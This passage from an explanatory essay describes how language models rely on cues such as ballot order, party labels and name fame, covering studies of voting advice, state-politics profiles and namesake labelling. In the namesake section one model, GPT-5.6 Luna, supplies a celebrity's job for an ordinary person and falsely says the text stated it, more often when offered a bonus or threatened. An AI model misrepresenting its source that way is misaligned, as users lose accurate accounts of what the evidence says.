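f(1) = 0.134 − 0.391 + 0.264 − 0.127 = −0.120

so a flip led an estimated 12.0% of Democratic partisans to vote for the wrong candidate. The figure for Republicans was 15.4%. With only 13 contests, both estimates are imprecise. The 95% confidence intervals run from 5.0% to 19.1% for Democrats and from 7.5% to 23.3% for Republicans, and a simpler straight-line version of f gives 12.4% and 10.9%.

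The average effect of a flip on a party's vote was still almost zero. The next table applies the two estimates to invented precincts of 1,000 partisan voters.

| Democrats and Republicans in the precinct | Mistaken Democrats | Mistaken Republicans | Change in the Democratic judge's votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800 and 200 | 96 | 31 | −65 |
| 500 and 500 | 60 | 77 | +17 |
| 200 and 800 | 24 | 123 | +99 |

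In the evenly split precinct, 137 people vote for the wrong judge, but the result moves by only 17 votes. The mistakes largely cancelled out across North Carolina because the state is fairly evenly split, much as a model's preferences for the first and second slots can cancel out in a win rate. The effect changes sign between the first and last rows, which distinguishes it from the ordinary advantage of being listed first. That advantage would help the same candidate everywhere.

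If voters used ballot order to infer candidates' parties, order should not matter when the ballot lists the parties. Arlotto and colleagues repeated the analysis on 17 judicial contests with party labels, 9 of them flipped, and found an effect close to zero. This is what their explanation predicts, although all nine flipped contests took place in 2020 or 2024, so the electorate was not quite the same. However, Reece and Thompson found little evidence that ballot order mattered more in races without labels. Their estimate of the effect of order is too imprecise to count against Arlotto and colleagues, and they did not compare the order with that of the presidential race.

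Some voters presumably relied on the same cue in the seven contests that were not flipped. They voted for their own party's judge, so their votes looked the same as those of people who knew the candidates. Reliance on a cue is visible only where the cue and the fact disagree. Similarly, when a language model answers "Sweden" for Astrid Lindgren, we can't tell from the answer whether it recalled the fact or relied on a cue such as her name.

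### National politics in place of local facts

Language models are trained on far more text about national politics than about any county or state legislature. In June 2023, political scientists asked ChatGPT, then running GPT-4, the same seven questions about the history and politics of every US state and territory. It produced 56 profiles averaging 456 words. The researchers then interviewed experts on 19 states. Each expert described the state's politics before reading the profile, then gave the profile marks out of ten.

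The marks for state politics were mostly low. Unprompted, 15 of the 19 experts made comments that the researchers read as signs of a drift towards national politics. The profile of Massachusetts described its Democratic record in national elections well, but gave little space to the Republicans who sometimes win statewide office. The profile of North Carolina listed voter identification, gerrymandering, health care and education as the main issues, which the expert said would fit most states, and did not mention the leaders of the state legislature, who hold much of the power.

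A person who knew only how a state votes for president might write similar answers, and would get much right. When ballots carry party labels, a precinct's vote for president predicts its vote for judge very closely (Reece and Thompson report a β of 0.95). But knowing how a state votes for president doesn't help name the president of its state senate, and it can mislead where a state party differs from the national one, as Utah's Republicans sometimes do.

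The evidence has several weaknesses. The researchers expected to find a national bias and decided themselves which comments counted as signs of it. They tested only one model, which developers replaced long ago, and did not compare its profiles with short ones written by people. Some of the emphasis on national politics may also be accurate, because state politics has become more national. The researchers attribute the bias to the loss of local newspapers and to paywalls on much of the remaining coverage. This is plausible, but they did not test it, for example by comparing states that have a lot of local news with states that have little. New Hampshire is some evidence against it, because journalists and scholars cover its presidential primary heavily, yet its profile was the shortest and didn't mention the primary.

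### Changing the label

Experiments on models can use matched controls that differ only in the party attached to a statement, which does deliberately what surnames and random draws did in North Carolina.

In *Gender and Political Bias in Large Language Models*, Yang, Han and Baldwin (2025) gave five models speeches from the European Parliament and asked whether each speaker had voted for or against the proposal under debate. The prompt either omitted the speaker's political group or named it. The table gives the percentage of votes that two of the models predicted correctly.

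| Political group | Gemini 2.5 Flash, group omitted | Gemini 2.5 Flash, group named | GPT-4o, group omitted | GPT-4o, group named |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Left (far left) | 68.4 | 68.4 | 75.2 | 77.4 |
| Greens (left) | 64.8 | 71.7 | 66.2 | 67.6 |
| Socialists and Democrats (centre-left) | 76.2 | 75.3 | 88.1 | 87.7 |
| Renew (liberal) | 80.6 | 85.6 | 88.5 | 89.9 |
| European People's Party (centre-right) | 79.6 | 83.0 | 83.0 | 82.7 |
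| Conservatives and Reformists (right) | 76.1 | 86.9 | 83.8 | 86.9 |
| Identity and Democracy (far right) | 80.4 | 85.0 | 86.1 | 88.6 |

Across five models and seven groups, naming the group raised accuracy in 26 of 35 cases and lowered it in 8. Many of the changes are small and could be due to chance, since each group had only 100 to 300 speeches.

A party label can raise a model's accuracy in two ways. It may help the model interpret an ambiguous speech, or the model may rely less on the speech and predict the group's usual vote. Both work well when members of a group vote together about 95% of the time. They would give different results for the few members who voted against their group, because a model that followed the label would predict those votes less accurately with the label than without it. Yang and colleagues do not report accuracy for these members separately.

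They did try removing the speeches, and two models' accuracy fell to about 50%, no better than guessing. They concluded that models do not simply rely on a speaker's gender or political group. But the prompts in that test gave only the topic and the speaker's gender, so the result does not show what a model does with a party label alone.

Peters, Hollbeck and colleagues (2026) came closer to a true swap in *Polistemics*. They gave GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Qwen3.6 Flash a short passage on the position of a party from the 2025 German or Dutch elections, then asked what the party thought about the issue. Three smaller models judged whether each answer was faithful to the passage, impartial and suitably confident. In one condition, the researchers kept the party's name but replaced its position with that of its furthest ideological opponent, as if the Greens had adopted a far-right policy.

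| Passage given to the model | Average score, German election |
|---|---|
| The party's own position, clearly stated | 97% |
| The opponent's position under the party's name | within 1 point of 97% |
| No relevant passage | 86% |
| A vague passage | 85% |
| Two contradictory passages | 80% |

When the passage was clear, the models mostly reported what it said, even though it contradicted what they had presumably learned about the party. They toned down strong language more often, especially GPT-5.4. Faithfully reporting the passage is scored as correct, but a voter might prefer a warning that the Greens have never held such a view.

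The scores fell when the passage was missing, vague or contradictory. The models might have filled the gap with what they associated with the party, or they might be overconfident about any unclear text. To distinguish these explanations, Peters and colleagues replaced the names with labels such as "Party A", for both clear and vague passages. The failures shifted with the party label and with the language of the answer, so the researchers concluded that the failures point to prior beliefs about parties.

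All of these parties are well known, so a model may be recalling real facts about them. But it has no facts about an unknown candidate for county judge, and the party label may be all it has. A direct test would give a model short biographies of an invented candidate that are identical except for the party (Democrat, Republican or none), then ask for the candidate's view on bail or sentencing. The difference between the answers would measure the effect of the label. Adding a view that is unusual for the party to the biography would test whether the label can override a stated fact.

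### Gemini's advice to German voters

A model giving voting advice has the opposite task, because it starts with a voter's opinions and has to name a party. Atkinson and Saproza (2026), in *Hi Gemini, Who Should I Vote For?*, used survey answers from 6,022 people who had voted in the 2025 German election. They gave Gemini 3 Flash each person's opinions on taxes, immigration and climate policy, along with how important each issue was to that person, and asked it which party the person should vote for.

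They compared its advice with a simple calculation based on political scientists' ratings of the parties:

match = −Σ importance × |voter's position − party's position|

Positions run from 1 to 11 and importance from 1 to 5. An invented voter places herself at 9 on restricting immigration (importance 5), 6 on lower taxes (importance 2) and 7 on putting growth before climate policy (importance 3). A party at 8 on all three issues scores −(5 × 1 + 2 × 2 + 3 × 1) = −12. A more radical party at 11, 8 and 10 scores −(5 × 2 + 2 × 2 + 3 × 3) = −23, so the recommendation is the moderate party.

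Gemini agreed with this expert model for just under 70% of respondents. It recommended the AfD, a far-right party, to 29% of them, compared with about 20% under the expert model and 15% who said they had voted for it. It recommended Die Linke, on the far left, to 2% instead of 5%, and also rarely named the BSW, a small party that is hard to place on the left–right scale. Chance cannot explain these differences, because when the researchers repeated the whole exercise, 85% of individual recommendations stayed the same and the totals for each party were nearly identical.

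Atkinson and Saproza offer several possible explanations but say they cannot tell which is right. The AfD may appear more often in the training text because it is controversial, and the two smaller parties less often. Gemini may rate the centre-right CDU/CSU as softer on immigration than the experts do, which would lead it to pick the AfD for voters who want strict immigration policy. It may also use a different rule, such as choosing the party that goes furthest in the voter's direction, and so pick the radical party for the invented voter.

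Frequency alone seems unlikely to explain the AfD's share, because the CDU/CSU has led most German governments since the war and must also appear often in the training text. Most of the additional AfD recommendations went to people for whom the expert model would have recommended the CDU/CSU or the liberal FDP. This would fit a strong association between the AfD's name and opposition to immigration. Frequency better explains the small parties' results. The prompt did not list the parties, so Gemini had to supply each name itself and may have left out parties that are rarely mentioned. Repeating the test with a prompt that lists the parties in shuffled order would show how much this matters.

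The advice would still have moved just over half of respondents to a party closer to their views on the three issues, and about 12% to one further away. People with little interest in politics would have gained the most. But three issues cover only a small part of what people vote on, and the researchers tested one model with numerical answers that few real users would type.

### Chatbots and local ballots in 2026

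In October, NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (2026) reported that some American voters were using chatbots to research their midterm ballots and even to choose candidates. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *‘Who should I vote for?’* describes how several people did this in that year's primaries and local elections.

Mia Taylor, a Democrat in Los Angeles County, photographed a ballot with dozens of local contests and asked Claude whom to vote for. Claude declined at first. When she asked for links to respected progressive groups and for strategic options, it gave her voter guides and a description of each race, and advised her to support the incumbent mayor. Chris Johnson, a libertarian in Atlanta, asked ChatGPT to judge candidates by their voting records, and it gave him a name. Rikki Powers of Baltimore spent an hour on his ballot instead of about 20, and checked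 some of the links.

Taylor supplied the political label herself by asking for progressive groups, whose endorsements Claude could then use in place of a party label. David Rand, who studies political persuasion at Cornell University, gave a chatbot much better information. Before a school board election, he uploaded an hour-long video of a campaign forum and asked which candidate best matched his values. The model had each candidate's own words, so it didn't need prior knowledge of them. But Rand warns that chatbots tend to present candidates through the user's own views.

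A chatbot that searches the web bases its answer on the pages it finds, so it no longer depends on whether its weights contain anything about a county judge. It could also find a missing party label. Reece and Thompson found that a simple Google search reveals the party of most candidates in North Carolina's unlabelled races. A chatbot that reported the party would spare voters the mistake of relying on ballot order, though the label may also lead them to give less weight to experience, as it did in Kirkland and Coppock's experiment.

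Search works less well when one candidate has written much more online than another. Suppose one school board candidate has a website with her views on ten issues, and her rival appears online only in a list of names. A voter who agrees with both on everything asks the model which is the better match. The model can find ten points of agreement with the first candidate and none with the second. Unless it explains that it found nothing about the rival's views, the voter will mistake missing information for disagreement.

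Yamil Velez, a political scientist at Columbia University, expects current tools to favour candidates who are more vocal in the local press and on social media. Campaigns have noticed, and some now publish more material in formats that seem to suit chatbots, such as bullet points. Velez also points out that most voters would never spend hours researching local candidates anyway, and that chatbots are becoming more accurate.

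So far, researchers have better measurements of how many people use chatbots than of how chatbots affect local contests. McQue (2026), in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*, reports that chatbots got voting facts wrong and recommended candidates. McQue cites a Pew survey in which about half of American adults used chatbots, 42% of them to search for information. Peters and colleagues cite an estimate that up to 13% of eligible British voters used conversational AI during the 2024 general election. *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models During the 2024 US Election* (2025) tracked how models' answers about candidates, issues and the electoral process changed over a presidential campaign, which had plenty of text about the main candidates.

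A team that includes Adam Berinsky and Charles Stewart of MIT is studying what chatbots tell voters about political races. Hsu reports in *Voters Are Asking A.I. About Elections. The Answers Can Vary by User* that the researchers consider it too early for firm conclusions about bias or accuracy. There seem to be no published figures yet on how often chatbots correctly describe candidates for county judge or school board, or on how much a candidate gains from having more text online. An experiment could measure that gain by giving a model two invented candidates with the same views, varying only how many pages it finds about each, and counting how often it recommends the candidate with more pages.

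## Does being famous count as evidence?

Every voter sees the same order, names and party labels on a ballot, but only some have heard of the candidates. Similarly, some names appear far more often than others in a language model's training text. Whether familiarity with a name is good evidence depends on the question, and psychologists have worked out fairly precisely when it helps.

### Why knowing less can help

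Goldstein and Gigerenzer (2002), in *Models of Ecological Rationality*, asked roughly a dozen Americans and Germans whether San Diego or San Antonio has more people. About two thirds of the Americans and all of the Germans correctly chose San Diego. All the Germans had heard of San Diego, but about half did not recognise San Antonio.

They seem to have used the recognition heuristic, the rule that if you recognise only one of two options, you infer that it ranks higher on whatever the question is about. The Americans could not use the rule because they knew both cities.

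The rule is only as good as its recognition validity, α, which is the cue validity of recognition. Among all the pairs in which a person recognises exactly one item, α is the share in which that item really does rank higher. When she recognises both items, she has to rely on what else she knows, and is right with probability β, the knowledge validity. When she recognises neither, she guesses. If she recognises n of N items and answers a question about every possible pair, her expected share of correct answers is

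f(n) = 2 × (n/N) × (N − n)/(N − 1) × α + (N − n)/N × (N − n − 1)/(N − 1) × ½ + (n/N) × (n − 1)/(N − 1) × β

Goldstein and Gigerenzer's example is a test on the 100 largest German cities, with α = 0.8 and β = 0.6. There are 4,950 possible pairs. For someone who recognises 50 of the cities, they divide up as follows:

| Cities she recognises in the pair | Number of pairs | Chance of being right | Expected correct answers |
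|---|---|---|---|
| One | 2,500 | 0.8 | 2,000 |
| Neither | 1,225 | 0.5 | 612.5 |
| Both | 1,225 | 0.6 | 735 |

She gets 3,347.5 of 4,950 right, a score of about 0.68. Someone who recognises all 100 cities has to rely on further knowledge every time and scores 0.60, while someone who recognises none scores 0.50. If α and β stay constant and α is larger than β, some level of partial ignorance always beats full recognition.

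In real people the effect is small. When 52 Chicago students took tests on American and German cities, they got 71.1% right on the American cities and 71.4% on the German ones. Goldstein and Gigerenzer also tried to produce the effect by repetition. They showed 16 Munich residents the names of American cities in weekly sessions, without teaching them anything about the cities. By the fourth week, the participants chose cities they knew only from the experiment over new ones 74% of the time. On questions repeated from the first week, their accuracy had dropped from 74.8% to 71.3%. Repeating a name can apparently make it familiar enough to mislead people who treat that familiarity as ordinary fame.

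### Do people ignore everything else?

Goldstein and Gigerenzer also made the stronger claim that no other cue can reverse a choice based on recognition. They taught 21 students that German cities with a major-league football team tend to be large. When the students then had to choose between a city they recognised but had just learned had no team and one they had never heard of, they still chose the recognised city in 273 of 296 cases.

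Oppenheimer (2003), in *Not so fast! (and not so frugal!)*, objected that people who recognise Berlin usually also know that it is large, so their choices do not show that they rely on recognition alone. He paired real places with invented ones such as "Heingjing" and asked people at Stanford which had more inhabitants. In one experiment, participants chose nearby towns, which they knew to be small, 37% of the time. In the other, they chose places known for something other than size, such as Chernobyl and Nantucket, slightly over 40% of the time. Both rates are below the 50% expected from guessing.

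Gigerenzer and Goldstein (2011), in *The recognition heuristic*, replied that someone who already knows a town is small has nothing to infer. They also argued that a set of pairs containing invented cities has no recognition validity, so there is no way to tell whether the rule suits it. In their account, people use the rule where it works. People's judgments followed the rule 89% of the time when they compared the populations of Swiss cities, for which recognition is a good guide (α = 0.86), but only 54% of the time when they judged how far cities lie from the centre of Switzerland, for which it is useless (α = 0.51).

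The reply accounts for Oppenheimer's results, but a person who first considers whether recognition is relevant is no longer using a single cue, which was much of the rule's appeal. Recognition does still seem to influence choices in its own right. The experiments in *The Simple Life* found that people chose objects because they recognised them, rather than because of other cues. Even a little training on the validity of recognition changed how much they used it.

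### Votes for Ben Griffin

Kam and Zechmeister (2013), in *Name Recognition and Candidate Support*, found that fame attracts votersʼ support, even though voting has no correct answer for fame to predict. In laboratory experiments, they flashed an invented candidate's name too briefly for people to notice it. People exposed to the name supported the candidate more than people who were not, according to Kam's (2013) summary of the work. The radio station WRVO (2014) reported the increase as 13%.

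The reason seems to be that people thought the familiar candidate was more likely to win. This is a kind of inference, but about popularity rather than fitness for office. The effect of the name faded when Kam and Zechmeister also indicated which candidate was the incumbent.

They then tested the idea outside the laboratory by putting up yard signs for a fictitious candidate during a real local election. According to WHYY's *Campaign signs influence how we vote more than you might realize*, the signs read "Ben Griffin" and stood on a busy street near a school. A few days later, the school's parent–teacher association sent out a survey. Respondents exposed to the signs supported Griffin more than those who were not. For actual campaigns, the political scientist Donald Green told WHYY that signs add 1 to 2 percentage points on average. One would expect a smaller effect there, because real opponents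 put up signs too and many voters know something else about the candidates.

A candidate can also benefit from another person's fame. Japan elects some members of its upper house nationally and others in local districts. *Share the Name, Share the Vote* (Fukumoto and Miwa, 2018) compared national candidates' vote shares in places where a local candidate happened to have the same surname and places where none did. Their vote shares were 69% larger where the names matched, which would turn a share of 1% into 1.69%. The difference remained after Fukumoto and Miwa controlled for how common the surname was in each prefecture. They attribute it to name recognition, though some voters may have mixed up the two candidates.

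### What a model has "heard of"

People can recognise a name and know nothing else about its owner. That state is hard to detect in a model. Li and Shi's NameRank gives credit only for specific facts, so it misses names that are familiar but empty. Asking a model whether it knows someone has the opposite fault. When Wang and Song (2026), in *When the Text Is Silent*, did this with invented names, Gemini 3.8 Flash claimed to know a specific real person for 20% of them and GPT-5.6 Luna for 14%. (Some of the names may belong to real people too obscure for the researchers' checks.)

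Yes-or-no recognition does not help much for well-known subjects either. A large model has been trained on text about both San Diego and San Antonio, so, like the Americans, it recognises both. A difference in how familiar the two names are could still influence its answer. Psychologists describe a similar rule, the fluency heuristic, in which people who recognise both options favour the one they recognise faster.

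Goldstein and Gigerenzer traced people's recognition of cities to newspaper coverage. Among German cities with over 100,000 inhabitants, the number of *Chicago Tribune* articles about a city correlated 0.70 with its population and 0.79 with the share of Chicago residents who recognised it. Large cities with little coverage, such as Essen and Dortmund, had low recognition rates. For a language model, the equivalent of the newspaper is its training text, which developers usually keep private.

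The OLMo models are an exception. In *Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models*, Mozafari, Piryani and Jatowt (2026) indexed the 7.4 trillion tokens used to train two OLMo models and counted mentions of people, places, organisations, artworks and products. From 5,000 candidates of each kind, they kept the 200 with the fewest mentions and the 200 with the most, 2,000 in all. They then asked the models to rate each one's popularity from 0 to 1,000, and separately to say which of two was more popular. The table shows how closely the larger model's judgments and Wikipedia page views each followed the number of mentions, as rank correlations averaged over the five kinds.

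| Group | Page views | Model's ratings | Model's comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 2,000 | 0.76 | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| Fewest mentions | 0.10 | 0.24 | 0.31 |
| Most mentions | 0.41 | 0.36 | 0.51 |

Choosing extremes raises the figures in the top row considerably. A model that could tell famous things from obscure ones, but could not rank the things within either group, would still do well on all 2,000. Within the obscure group, the model's popularity judgments correlate only weakly with how often a name appeared in its training data. For obscure people, a group that would include most candidates for county judge, the correlation for comparisons is 0.14.

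Mozafari and colleagues conclude that the models' judgments follow training exposure more closely than they follow Wikipedia popularity. Their correlations do not quite show this, because they compare both the judgments and page views with mentions, but not the judgments with page views. The correlations don't show that mentions cause the judgments either, since a model could also learn that someone is famous from texts that describe her as famous. There is stronger evidence that page views are no guide to which of two obscure people a model has read more about, since page views had virtually no correlation with mentions among rarely mentioned people (0.003).

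### Famous wrong answers

If models treat familiarity as evidence, they should choose a famous wrong option more often than an obscure one. *Knowing the Facts but Choosing the Shortcut* (Lehmann, Lee and colleagues, 2025) found that three cues, including popularity, influence models' numerical comparisons, such as which of two rivers is longer. *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* (Abdallah, Ali and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of popularity in multiple-choice questions. The researchers kept each question and its right answer the same and changed only the wrong options, using page views to measure fame.

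On 874 multi-step questions, Claude 4.5 Sonnet got 65.1% right when the wrong options were drawn at random from a pool, and 58.7% when they were all more famous than the right answer. Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 62.8% to 55.4%. When the right answer was the most famous option, both models did slightly better than they had with random wrong options.

Some older, smaller models showed no such drop. Llama-3-8B barely changed, and Gemma-2-9B improved from 29.3% to 33.6%. Abdallah and colleagues suggest that a world-famous name with little connection to the question can be easier to rule out than an obscure but plausible one.

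They also report a strong negative correlation between being right and the fame of the option chosen, averaging −0.86 across 22 open models. Most of this correlation results from the study's design, because if the right answer is the least famous option, every mistake is a choice of something more famous. The changes in accuracy are better evidence, but they are modest.

In a variant where "None of the above" was the right answer, the open models chose it 11% of the time. They chose the most famous name 34% of the time and the two obscure names the remaining 55%, or about 27% each. Fame gave an option some advantage, but the larger problem was that the models seldom chose "None of the above".

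### A celebrity's name on a stranger

In these questions, the model has learned too little about the right answer or gives it too little weight. Wang and Song studied a different situation, in which a model has learned a lot about a celebrity but nothing about the person it has to describe, who has the same name.

Researchers took the 995 people with the most-viewed biographies on English Wikipedia between October 2025 and October 2026, and wrote short texts about ordinary people with the same names. They asked three commercial models, Claude Sonnet 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna, to label each person's occupation, country, age bracket and gender. The models were told to use only what the text stated or clearly implied, and otherwise to choose "cannot determine".

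Each text also appeared with up to four matched control names: one that shared the celebrity's first name, one that shared the surname, one that differed from the full name by a single edit, and an unrelated invented name suited to the same region and gender. If a model gives a label for the celebrity's name but not for the controls, the difference must come from something it associates with that full name, not from what the name suggests about origin or sex.

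Some texts contradicted the celebrity's real life. One described the person as a 58-year-old plumber in Winnipeg, and another version implied the same facts through a birth year and a mention of leaking pipes. The models recognised 93–99% of the celebrities, but they never gave a remembered label instead of the one the text stated or implied. At least in texts this short and clear, they didn't make the kind of mistake Mistral-7B made about where Li Wei lived.

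Other texts left out all four attributes and mentioned only details such as joining a choir. Claude and Gemini never filled in an occupation, age or country. When the text used a celebrity's name instead of an invented one, GPT-5.6 Luna gave the celebrity's occupation 17.0 percentage points more often, the age 14.9 points more often and the country 6.8 points more often. Given a text about a Sheryl Crow who likes long walks and keeps a vegetable garden, Luna labelled her an entertainer and wrongly stated that the text identified her as one.

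Names that shared only a first name or surname with a celebrity had no effect, and near misses had an effect about 1% of the time. Wang and Song set aside 695 of the 995 celebrities before forming their hypotheses, and the three differences also appeared in that group. They also found that the occupation effect was zero for the celebrities Luna did not recognise, but there were only 14 of these. Even at a rate of 17%, a group of 14 would show no cases about one time in 13, so the control names are much better evidence that the effect depends on recognition.

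Steady public attention mattered more than the number of page views. The occupation effect was 30.7 points for celebrities with sustained attention and 7.3 for those whose attention came in a single month. Steady fame probably leaves more text for a model to learn from, and a burst of attention in 2026 may have come after Luna's training data ended.

### True of the celebrity, wrong for the task

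Luna filled in 359 labels for occupation, age and country under the standard instructions, and 354 of them (98.6%) were true of the celebrity.

They are still invalid, because the task was to record what each text supports. According to the encyclopedia, the singer Sheryl Crow is an entertainer. It has no information about a gardener of the same name, and the text does not mention the gardener's job. The 98.6% therefore measures Luna's memory of celebrities, not the cue validity of a famous name for strangers who share it. That would presumably be far lower, since few of them are entertainers.

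The instructions did not ask Luna to guess who "Sheryl Crow" was. Guessing the singer would be sensible, since nothing in the text rules her out and most mentions of the name in ordinary writing surely do refer to her. But labels based on such guesses can distort research even when every text really is about the celebrity. Suppose a researcher wants to know how often short biographies state a person's job. She has 500 texts about men and 500 about women, none of which mentions a job. If 200 of the men and 100 of the women have celebrities' names, a model that fills in a job for 17% of those will report jobs for 34 men and 17 women. The researcher will then find a difference between the two sets of texts, although neither set states any jobs.

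Luna recalls a fact about the singer but has none stored about the gardener. For the gardener, the model uses the name as a surface cue and gives a fact about someone else, much as some Japanese voters may have done. More knowledge of the celebrity would not help, because it would only give the model more facts to misapply.

Wang and Song ran each prompt once, so it is less clear whether these answers are stable. A rate of 17% could mean that Luna always fills in the occupation for about one celebrity in six, or that it occasionally does so for all of them.

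### Threats, bonuses and warnings

Adding a sentence to the instructions greatly changed Luna's behaviour. The table shows how much more often, in percentage points, Luna gave the remembered label for a celebrity's name than for an invented one when the text contained no relevant information.

| Change to the prompt | Occupation | Age | Country |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.0 | 14.9 | 6.8 |
| Work as fast as possible | 20.0 | 16.8 | 11.0 |
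| Inaccurate annotators will lose the job | 25.7 | 23.1 | 16.6 |
| A bonus for every specific label | 29.3 | 27.4 | 14.6 |
| A warning that the person is only a namesake | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The name replaced by a placeholder | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The bonus penalises "cannot determine", so Kalai and colleagues' argument about scoring predicts its effect. The threat's effect is more surprising, because the threat demands accuracy and a careful annotator would respond by sticking to the text. But if a model treats accuracy as being right about the world, supplying a well-remembered fact looks safer than leaving a blank. A researcher who adds such a threat to make the labels more reliable may make them less reliable. Neither the bonus nor the threat had any real effect on Claude or Gemini, whose rates stayed at or below 0.1 points.

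The warning and the placeholder both removed the effect completely, but they have drawbacks. The warning states that the person may share a name with a public figure and is not that figure. It made Luna too cautious about gender, even when pronouns in the text made it clear, and Luna's accuracy on those texts fell from 85.9% to 77.7%. The warning would also be false in a real collection, where some texts are about the celebrity.

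When a placeholder replaced the name, all three models labelled gender correctly in every text that indicated it. But this method requires software that reliably finds every name, and it is useless when the aim is to find out whom a text is about. Wang and Song also suggest running each text with and without the name, and using the answer from the nameless version when the two differ. This raised Luna's overall accuracy from 96.5% to 99.9%, but doubled the number of requests.

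### Fame and leadership

A model can respond to fame even when it leaves every factual label blank. Wang and Song gave the models notes about job applicants and asked them to score each applicant's suitability as a senior leader from 1 to 10, based only on the note. Some notes mentioned only hobbies, such as baking bread.

On those notes, a celebrity's name raised Gemini's average score by 0.28 points, from 1.08. Gemini had never filled in a celebrity's occupation, age or country, so a check of those labels alone would have missed its response to the name. Luna's average rose by 0.22 points, from 4.70, but the increase was not statistically significant in the 695 celebrities held back for confirmation. Claude gave nearly everyone a 5, whatever the name.

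Luna's scores also changed when the note mentioned a celebrity. For an applicant with a neutral name, a sentence about once meeting a celebrity briefly at an airport raised the score by 0.19 points if the rest of the note was about hobbies, but lowered it by 0.25 if the note gave the applicant's job, age and income. Even if having famous friends were a qualification, that would not easily explain why the effect of a chance meeting changed direction.

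## Do models use cues even when they know the facts?

A model that wrongly names the more famous of two rivers as the longer one may not have stored their lengths, or may have stored them but be unable to recall them. Calderon and colleagues separated these two problems. Or the model may be able to recall both lengths but answer from a surface cue instead. Researchers can study this last case with number comparisons, because they can ask for each length separately and work out which river the model should have chosen.

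### The Danube and the Nile

Lehmann and colleagues did this for ten attributes: the length of rivers, the height of mountains and buildings, the population of cities and countries, the capacity of stadiums, the enrolment of universities, the atomic number of elements, the hotness of peppers and the number of people's social media followers. They took up to 1,000 of the best-known items for each attribute. They paired every item with one from the half of the list with larger values and one from the half with smaller values, so some pairs were close in value and others far apart.

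The researchers gave ten open models, with 1 to 32 billion weights, twelve prompts about each pair. They used three wordings to ask for the larger item and three to ask for the smaller, each with the items in both orders. They also asked separately for each item's number in three wordings and kept the answer in which the model was most confident.

Suppose a model puts the Danube at 2,500 km and the Nile at 6,000 km. Both figures are too low, but they rank the rivers correctly, so the pair counts towards the model's numerical accuracy. If the model then names the Danube as the longer river, that answer lowers both its pairwise accuracy (the share of direct comparisons it gets right) and its internal consistency (the share of comparisons that agree with its own numbers).

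Rankings based on the models' numerical answers were much more accurate than the models' direct comparisons of two items, and the smallest models' comparisons were barely better than chance. Mistral-7B and Llama3-8B gave numbers that ranked items more accurately than those of some much larger models, but did worse when asked to compare the items directly, which a lack of knowledge can't explain.

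### Making the cues independent

The researchers suspected models of using three surface cues: the order of the two items, their popularity (measured by page views) and word association. For word association, they used word embeddings, which represent words as lists of numbers so that words used in similar contexts get similar lists. They measured whether each item's name was closer to words such as "longest" or "shortest". The Mystic River's name is closer to the "long" words than the Bega River's, but the Mystic is shorter (113 km versus 256 km), so this cue gives the wrong answer for that pair.

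The cues are often right, which makes it hard to see when a model is relying on them. The more popular item was also the larger one in 68% of country pairs and 61% of river pairs. Popularity was no better than chance for buildings, and it was right only 24% of the time for chemical elements, because light elements such as hydrogen and carbon are the best known.

Lehmann and colleagues therefore built a balanced subset of the answers. They sorted the answers by four yes-or-no features: whether the larger item was the more popular one, whether it came first, whether word association favoured it, and whether the model's own numbers ranked the pair correctly. They then took the same number of answers from each of the 16 possible combinations, as many as the rarest one contained. Each feature is therefore present in half the selected answers, whatever the values of the other three. This left 3,872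 of Qwen3-32B's 18,322 answers about rivers.

They measured each feature's influence with a risk ratio:

risk ratio = accuracy when the feature favours the right answer ÷ accuracy when it does not

In an invented example, a model correctly answers 300 of 500 questions where the larger item is the more popular one, and 250 of 500 where it is not. The risk ratio is 0.60 ÷ 0.50 = 1.2, and a ratio of 1 would mean that popularity made no difference. A ten-point gain from 80% to 90% gives a ratio of 1.125, so ratios from models with different baseline accuracies are not comparable.

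The last column of the next table translates the ratios into accuracies for an imaginary model that is right half the time overall.

| Feature | Risk ratio | Accuracy with and without the feature's help |
|---|---|---|
| Order | almost 2 in Qwen3-1.7B | about 67% and 33% |
| Popularity | about 1.1 to 1.25 | between 52% and 48%, and 56% and 44% |
| Word association | about 1.05 to 1.15 | between 51% and 49%, and 53% and 47% |
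| The model's own numbers | about 1.5 in the largest models | 60% and 40% |

The order of the items was the strongest cue in every model, and in most small and medium-sized models it mattered more than the models' own numerical estimates. The evidence for order is the most reliable because the researchers could swap the items and leave everything else the same. They could not change how popular a river is, so the apparent effect of popularity may partly reflect something else the model has learned about the river.

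Half the prompts asked for the larger item and half for the smaller. A simple tendency to name famous things would have helped on the larger-item prompts and hurt on the others, roughly cancelling out. But the popularity ratio stayed above 1, so models seem to have used fame as a sign of size, much as people do with the recognition heuristic.

### Predicting choices from cues alone

Lehmann and colleagues then tried to predict each model's choices without using any of its knowledge. They fitted a logistic regression, a standard formula for predicting a choice between two options, using only whether the item listed first was the more popular one and whether word association favoured it. A constant term accounted for any general preference for the first or second position. They fitted the formula separately for each model, attribute and wording, and tested it on answers they had not used to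 fit it.

This predictor was right 59% to 70% of the time on average, depending on the model. It predicted the smallest models' choices better than the models' own numbers did, but the numbers were slightly better predictors for the largest models.

The predictor had an advantage because the researchers fitted it to each model's past choices, but did not fit the numbers. Even so, it was right only 59% and 60% of the time for the two models with about a billion weights, where a coin toss would be right 50% of the time. Its lead over those two models' numbers is as much evidence that the numbers had little influence on the choices as that the cues had a lot.

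Comparing the two predictions with the model's actual choice gives four cases:

| Case | Choice matches the model's numbers | Choice matches the cue predictor | Likely basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | No | Numbers |
| 2 | Yes | Yes | Either |
| 3 | No | Yes | Cues |
| 4 | No | No | Neither |

The smallest models had more answers in case 3 than in case 1, and the largest had more in case 1. This comparison matters more than either count alone because a model choosing at random would have equally many answers in each case. Case 3 also explains why Mistral-7B and Llama3-8B made poor comparisons even though their numbers were fairly good. They often followed cues that contradicted those numbers.

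Case 2 has the same problem as "Sweden" for Astrid Lindgren, since knowledge and cue lead to the same answer. The researchers reran those prompts with the two items swapped. In nearly every model, about 30% of the answers moved to case 1, because the model gave the same answer although the predictor now favoured the other item. In small and medium-sized models, many other answers moved to case 3, so the choice had depended on the order.

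### When the numbers win

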